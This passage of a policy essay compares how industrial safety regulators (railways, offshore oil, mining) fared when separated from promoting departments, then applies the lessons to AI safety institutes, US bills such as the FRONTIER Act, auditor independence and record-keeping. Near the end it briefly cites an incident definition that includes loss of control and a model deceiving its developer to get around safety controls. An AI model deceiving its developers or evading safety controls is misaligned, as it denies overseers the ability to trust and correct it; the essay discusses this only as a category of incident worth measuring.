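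The economists Jerry Ellig and Patrick McLaughlin attribute about 89% of the fall in the accident rate to the Staggers Act of 1980, which freed railways to set most of their own prices and drop unprofitable services. The Mercatus Center's *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety*, a summary of their study, explains that price controls had left many railways too poor to maintain their track. Deregulation also let them run more trains straight to their destinations, which reduced the dangerous work of sorting wagons in yards.

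To separate this effect from that of safety rules, Ellig and McLaughlin counted words such as "must" and "prohibited" in the federal regulations that applied to railways. They estimated how accident rates varied with the number of these restrictions and with the time since the Staggers Act. Safety restrictions quadrupled after 1975, but most of the fall in accidents came after 1980 and had little connection with the number of restrictions.

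Word counts are a crude measure of safety regulation. One rule about worn rails may prevent more accidents than a hundred rules about paperwork, and a word count does not show how strictly inspectors enforced the rules. The study also models the effect of the Staggers Act as growing over time, so its estimate of that effect may include other gradual improvements, such as better technology.

Ian Savage, another economist, gives regulators more credit. The OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010) describes his account, in which deregulation gave railways the money to invest, stronger enforcement made sure that they did, and federal funds improved level crossings. It also quotes Rune Elvik, who reviewed studies of transport deregulation and warned that its link with safer railways was only a statistical association. The 89% figure is therefore too precise, but it is hard to dispute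 that an industry's finances can greatly affect its safety. Oil and copper prices could similarly affect safety in drilling and mining after a split.

### Canada's offshore boards

On 12 March 2009 a helicopter taking workers to oil installations off Newfoundland crashed into the sea, killing 17 of the 18 people on board. The board that regulated offshore safety there also issued exploration licences and oversaw the development of oilfields. Robert Wells, a retired judge who led the inquiry into helicopter safety, recommended in 2010 that governments create a separate offshore safety regulator. If they would not, he wanted an autonomous safety division inside the Newfoundland board, with its own leadership and budget.

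The federal and provincial governments kept the combined boards. The Newfoundland board had already stopped routine night flights and required faster helicopter rescue when a 2014 law gave the boards clearer powers over workplace safety. In 2025 governments added offshore wind power to the boards' work.

Newfoundland's offshore industry had no fatal helicopter crash in the ten years after the 2009 accident, although in July 2011 a helicopter dropped to within 38 feet of the sea before its crew regained control. Such crashes are rare, so ten years without one is weak evidence that flying became safer. The 2009 crash is also a poor test of the board's structure, because it began with a gearbox failure and the federal transport department regulated the aircraft.

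A combined regulator can impose costly penalties. In January 2018 the board suspended the operations of the SeaRose, a floating production vessel, because the crew had failed to move it away from an approaching iceberg in March 2017, ten months earlier. In November 2018 the SeaRose's equipment leaked about 250,000 litres of oil, the largest spill in the province's offshore history. These few events cannot show whether a separate regulator would have acted sooner or prevented the spill.

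### Rival causes and pathways

A supporter of separation could reply that a split improves safety through inspections, rules and publicity. A regulator that no longer promotes an industry may ask for more inspectors, write stricter rules and be more willing to issue press releases about companies that its predecessor was trying to attract. Extra inspections that result from the split are part of its effect on safety, but they are a rival cause of the improvement if they would have happened anyway.

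Suppose a government splits a regulator after a disaster, inspections rise from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, and every 100 extra inspections prevent one death. The increase prevents ten deaths a year. The number due to the split depends on how many inspections the government would have funded after the disaster if it had kept the agency combined. If it would have funded 2,000 anyway, the split prevents none of those deaths. If it would have stayed at 1,000, the split prevents all ten. If it would have funded 1,600, the split prevents four.

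Researchers often hold inspections constant to remove the effect of rival causes, but this also removes any benefit the split produced through inspections. They would then estimate that the split prevented none of the ten deaths, whatever the combined agency would have done, and they would be wrong in two of these three cases. If they ignored the rise in inspections, they would make the opposite mistake and estimate that the split prevented all ten.

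In December 1990 the British government moved the Railway Inspectorate from the Department of Transport to the Health and Safety Executive. The inspectorate had about 35 staff throughout the 1980s and about 70 by March 1994. The OECD attributes this growth partly to earlier accidents and partly to preparations for privatising the railways, which would probably have required more inspectors even without the move.

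Records from before and after a split can help to tell the two apart.

| Record | Evidence of a rival cause | Evidence of a pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Safety spending was already rising, or rose as much at regulators that had a disaster but no split | Spending rose after the split and stayed high once public attention had faded |
| Inspection rates | A new law fixed the number of inspections, or the old body had already begun hiring | The new managers restored inspections that the old body had cut to meet promotional targets |
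| Rule-making | The old body had already issued the rules or was about to | The new body issued rules that officials responsible for promotion had blocked |

Internal memos and budget requests would be especially useful because they can show what safety officials asked for and who refused. If the old agency's chiefs repeatedly rejected requests for more inspectors and the new agency's chiefs approved them, the split probably contributed to the increase in inspectors. If the finance ministry rejected the requests, moving the inspectors to another agency might have changed little.

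Several important changes in the four industries look more like separate causes of safety improvements than effects of reorganisation. The US Bureau of Mines almost doubled its metal and nonmetal inspectors in 1971, two years before it lost them. Britain's energy department made emergency shutdown valves compulsory before the 1991 transfer, and the interim US offshore bureau issued new well rules before the 2011 split. The growth of Britain's offshore inspectorate after 1991 is harder to classify, because the Piper Alpha inquiry led to both the transfer and the extra money.

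A disaster can raise a regulator's budget for several years, so timing alone cannot show whether the disaster or the split that followed it increased inspections. But if inspections rose equally after disasters whether or not the regulator was split, and later fell back only at the combined regulators, the split would deserve credit for preserving the increase, even though the disaster caused it.

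## What the evidence implies for AI safety bodies

Since 2023 several governments have set up bodies to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Most of these bodies belong to departments that also promote AI, much as Britain's offshore inspectors once belonged to the Department of Energy. But few of them can forbid anything, and the industrial evidence applies much better to those few than to the rest.

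### Where the bodies sit

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also runs the government's plan to attract data centres and spread the use of AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and focused it on risks such as cyberattacks and weapons. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with the AI company Anthropic to explore using AI in public services.

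The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Department of Commerce's standards agency. The department has a legal duty to promote American business, and since October 2025 it has run a programme to export American AI. The centre was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it. He also told it to oppose foreign rules that would burden American companies, which gave the testing body itself some promotional work.

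| Body | Parent | Power over AI companies | Resources | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Technology department | Set up without legal powers; tests models by agreement | About £66 million a year in 2025 | By the parent |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | NIST, Department of Commerce | Set up without legal powers; tests models by agreement | About a tenth of the UK institute's budget | By the parent and partly by the centre |
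| EU AI Office | European Commission's digital department | Can demand information, test models, have them withdrawn and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | More than 125 staff in 2025 | By the office itself |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Set up without legal powers | Paid through its parent | By the parent and the ministry |
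| South Korea AI Safety Institute | State electronics research institute, under the science ministry | None of its own; the ministry enforces the AI law | Paid through its parent | By the ministry |

The EU AI Office comes closest to a dual mandate. Its staff enforce the rules for the most capable models and also help companies and public bodies develop and adopt AI. It has been able to have models withdrawn and seek fines only since August 2026, so it has almost no enforcement record. Japan has put its AI institute under the same economy ministry from which it removed nuclear safety regulation in 2012. But the institute mostly writes guidance and develops tests, whereas the nuclear regulator decided whether reactors could run.

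An agency's place on an organisation chart may also not show who it currently reports to. By November 2026, CAISI's staff were reporting to the White House, and the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its previous head had resigned in July after three months, without a public explanation (Collins, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026). Reporting to the White House may help safety officials be heard, as creating a separate offshore safety bureau apparently did within the Interior Department. But the White House promotes AI at least as keenly as Commerce does, and outsiders cannot check the centre's findings now that it has stopped publishing them.

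The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes the centre's budget as precarious and about a tenth of its British counterpart's, but credits the centre with rigorous evaluations that have won the trust of industry and government (*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*). In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and keep it in the Commerce Department (House Science Committee, 2026). A related draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, roughly ten times the current budget if the FAS comparison is right. Congress would still have to vote the money separately.

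### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. Earlier that month he had dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The White House has since set up a task force on "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI. The Director of National Intelligence chairs it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

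The task force gave developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before they have a common standard to apply.

An auditor who wants a company to hire it again has a reason to be lenient. In a randomised experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The White House could apply the same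 method to AI auditors without reorganising any public body, although there may be too few qualified auditors to assign at random.

### Three bills, one department

Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would replace voluntary commitments with law. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None had become law by early December 2026.

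| Bill | Stage | Who would test models | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Published in July, since revised by Rep. Lori Trahan | Private verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Sen. Adam Schiff on 3 December | Private verification organisations | Advanced models need approval before release |
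| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft of 2 December from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them |

The sponsors mostly want the regulator to be independent of AI companies. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself," and Maloy spoke of bringing in "an outside set of eyes". The bills do much less to protect the regulator from a department that promotes business.

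According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the private verifiers were independent of the AI industry. But the commerce secretary would have appointed the regulator, a new under secretary, and the summary mentions no fixed term or similar check on the department's influence.

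The July version also gave the commerce secretary sole power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. If the secretary hesitated for fear of harming a valuable company, no other federal agency could have acted on those grounds. A final order would have lapsed after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding, so the secretary would have repeatedly had to choose between safety and the company's business.

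The verifiers would have judged whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This partly addresses the complaint that safety-only regulators ignore the benefits lost to delay, but it also leaves private firms to judge how much risk the public should bear.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that a single line in the bill's definitions created the under secretary's post. That official would have had 180 days to write three sets of rules. The histories of US mining and British offshore oil suggest that the size of the new office's staff and budget would matter at least as much as its place in government.

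Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a wider separation, with a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. His bill would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The new department would move the regulator out of the Commerce Department, but its head would still answer to the president. Since the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, even a commission whose members serve fixed terms might offer little protection from a president who wanted faster AI development. Congress can still decide which tasks to combine in one body, but it has less power to limit the president's control over that body.

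### Independence from whom

Campaigners for AI regulation usually worry more about companies than about sponsoring departments. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups told Senate leaders that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety" (ARI (2026)). They asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, but took no position on which department should be in charge. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff (2026)) called for "truly independent monitors" inside the companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes something similar, modelled on the examiners who oversee large banks and nuclear plants.

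Putting examiners inside companies has its own risks. American nuclear plants closer to one of the regulator's regional offices had fewer safety incidents, which suggests that regular contact helps. But the FAA supervisor who let Southwest fly uninspected aircraft also had regular contact with the airline. Governments could reduce the risk of such leniency by rotating examiners between companies and having a second team recheck some of their work.

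The argument for keeping AI safety bodies close to companies is that they need access to models and scarce expertise. CAISI and the UK institute have tested models because developers agreed to let them, and the developers employ many of the people who understand those models best. The Burgoyne committee made much the same argument about Britain's offshore inspectors. Lord Cullen later found those inspectors' work superficial, so being close to expertise does not ensure that inspectors use it well.

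Expertise is a harder problem in AI because some of the necessary methods do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed an OpenAI plan for a federal framework and found that the plan's most important requirements, including third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks, relied on methods that nobody had yet developed. A regulator that left Commerce would need those methods just as much. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed a larger role for federal bodies in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). This might help build that expertise outside the companies.

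Companies also use their knowledge to influence the law. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous model. Schiff was glad that the biggest companies were asking for regulation. Both reactions are reasonable, because developers know which rules are practical but also gain when those rules are mild. A regulator in any department would have to deal with their lobbying.

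The last argument is about speed. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, but object that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Creating a new department could take even longer. A government that wants speed and separation could move a working AI institute intact before giving it new powers, as Britain did with its offshore safety division.

### How far the industrial evidence transfers

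Mine and reactor regulators could stop work, so officials promoting those industries could gain by persuading them not to. There is less reason to pressure an AI safety institute that can only test and advise. Its parent department might still discourage it from examining a favoured company, soften its reports or keep them secret. The right to publish and guaranteed access to models may help such an institute more than moving it to a different department.

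A safety body's parent department matters more when the body can block a release. The EU AI Office has that power, and the US government has begun to use a similar one. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's unpublished framework for new models as licensing in practice. The June order shows that a department that promotes AI can impose a large cost on an AI company, just as Britain's energy department imposed one on oil companies when it made emergency shutdown valves compulsory. But because the Commerce Department has not published its reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it would treat every company alike.

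AI also has no accident record comparable to a century of mining deaths. Suppose a reorganisation halves the rate of serious incidents, and researchers compare equal periods before and after it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 45 incidents in the first period and 23 in the second. At ten incidents a year before the reform, each period would have to last four and a half years. Over those nine years, AI models and their uses would change so much that the comparison would be hard to interpret.

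Comparing countries is also difficult because companies often release the same AI model in many of them, whereas Britain and Norway could regulate separate oil platforms in different ways. If the EU AI Office makes a developer fix a flaw, users in Japan may benefit too, so researchers cannot use Japan to estimate what would have happened without the EU's action. Shared models do make it easier to compare regulators, because institutes in several countries can test the same model and see which institutes miss serious flaws.

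Many governments promote AI for intelligence work and defence as well as for economic growth, whereas energy ministries mainly wanted oil or electricity. The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Commission, which spent most of its money and attention on weapons and on promoting nuclear power. Moving an AI safety body from an economic department to a security agency would therefore still leave it under an organisation that promotes AI.

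Security work can also help safety. A team that measures how well a model attacks computer networks produces knowledge that both spies and safety officials can use. In the two-task model, this makes g, the interference between tasks, smaller or even negative, so separating the tasks could lose useful cooperation. The conflict appears later, when test results give reason to hold back a model that the government wants to use. A government could keep the testing shared and give the release decision to someone who does not need the model.

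In the broader comparison of US agencies, those that combined regulation with other work met their goals less well. This finding adds little here because most of those agencies did not regulate a technology whose makers also supplied the regulator's test material.

### Records to start before any reorganisation

Britain's offshore leak records began only after the change of regulator, and AI bodies could avoid the same gap by starting their records now. Each body could log which models it tested, how many days it had before release, what it found, what the company changed, and which requests for staff or money its superiors refused. CAISI could keep such a log even while it publishes nothing, and deposit copies with Congress's audit office. An outside copy is useful because an agency can change what it reports. Soon after the recent merger of the US offshore bureaus, the new agency removed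 several measures from its annual performance table.

Unlike a mine, an AI model can be archived as an exact copy, so evaluation teams from before and after a reorganisation could test the same models with equal time and tools. Researchers could also deliberately train flaws into some models and count how many each team finds. If the old team found 12 of 20 planted flaws and the new team found 16, chance could explain the gap, but 60 and 80 out of 100 would be convincing. These tests would measure skill, but promotional pressure is more likely to affect what officials do with a finding, so the log should also record what technical staff recommended and what their superiors decided.

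| Measure | Sign of better oversight | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Fewer serious incidents for the same amount of use | Companies report more when they trust the regulator or fear a fine |
| Evaluation findings acted on | Companies fix a larger share of serious flaws before release | Evaluators can raise the share by reporting only flaws that are easy to fix |
| Releases delayed or changed | A second test confirms that the delay removed a serious flaw | Companies may fix flaws in advance, so a strict regulator may cause few delays |
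| Staff advice overruled | Superiors rarely reject safety advice, and record their reasons when they do | Staff may stop giving unwelcome advice |

Researchers need to count incidents using the same definition before and after the reform. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a usable one, which covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or unauthorised access to them, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Researchers should compare reports of these incidents with incidents that companies cannot easily hide, such as break-ins that the victims discover themselves. The French nuclear study made a similar comparison using automatic shutdowns.

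State incident records could provide a continuous data series even if federal agencies are reorganised. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws covering incident reporting by developers of advanced models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new reporting duties of this kind, but none of the December bills would override stronger state laws.

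Researchers also need to know how quickly the hazard is growing, just as mining analysts need hours worked to interpret accident counts. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can develop new AI systems on their own. If that ability doubled while serious incidents stayed level, oversight might be improving.

### Spacing the reforms out

If Congress creates a regulator, sets standards and makes developers liable on the same day, researchers won't be able to tell which change worked. The SAFE AI Act draft would separate some of these changes by accident. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, and most other measures would take effect 18 months later, so researchers could study the emergency powers alone in the meantime.

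A government could reorganise one type of testing at a time. Suppose it moves cybersecurity testing to a separate agency in January and biological testing a year later. During that year, the share of serious cybersecurity findings that companies fix before release rises from 50% to 70%, and the share for biological findings from 50% to 60%. The 10-point rise common to both probably has a shared cause, such as public attention, so the move may explain the other 10 points of the cybersecurity rise. Choosing the first type by lot would stop officials from starting with the one they expect to improve anyway.

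The comparison would still be imperfect, because the same few companies would deal with both teams and might change how they handle findings from both. Biological flaws may also be harder to fix than cybersecurity flaws. Moving more types of testing, in a random order over several years, would give a firmer answer, but each extra stage would leave some of the work with the old department for longer.

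Governments can give the existing body emergency powers and more evaluators immediately, then move its teams to the new department in stages. This would avoid delaying urgent safeguards and let researchers compare how the same powers worked under the old department and the new one. The British offshore transfer did not allow that comparison.
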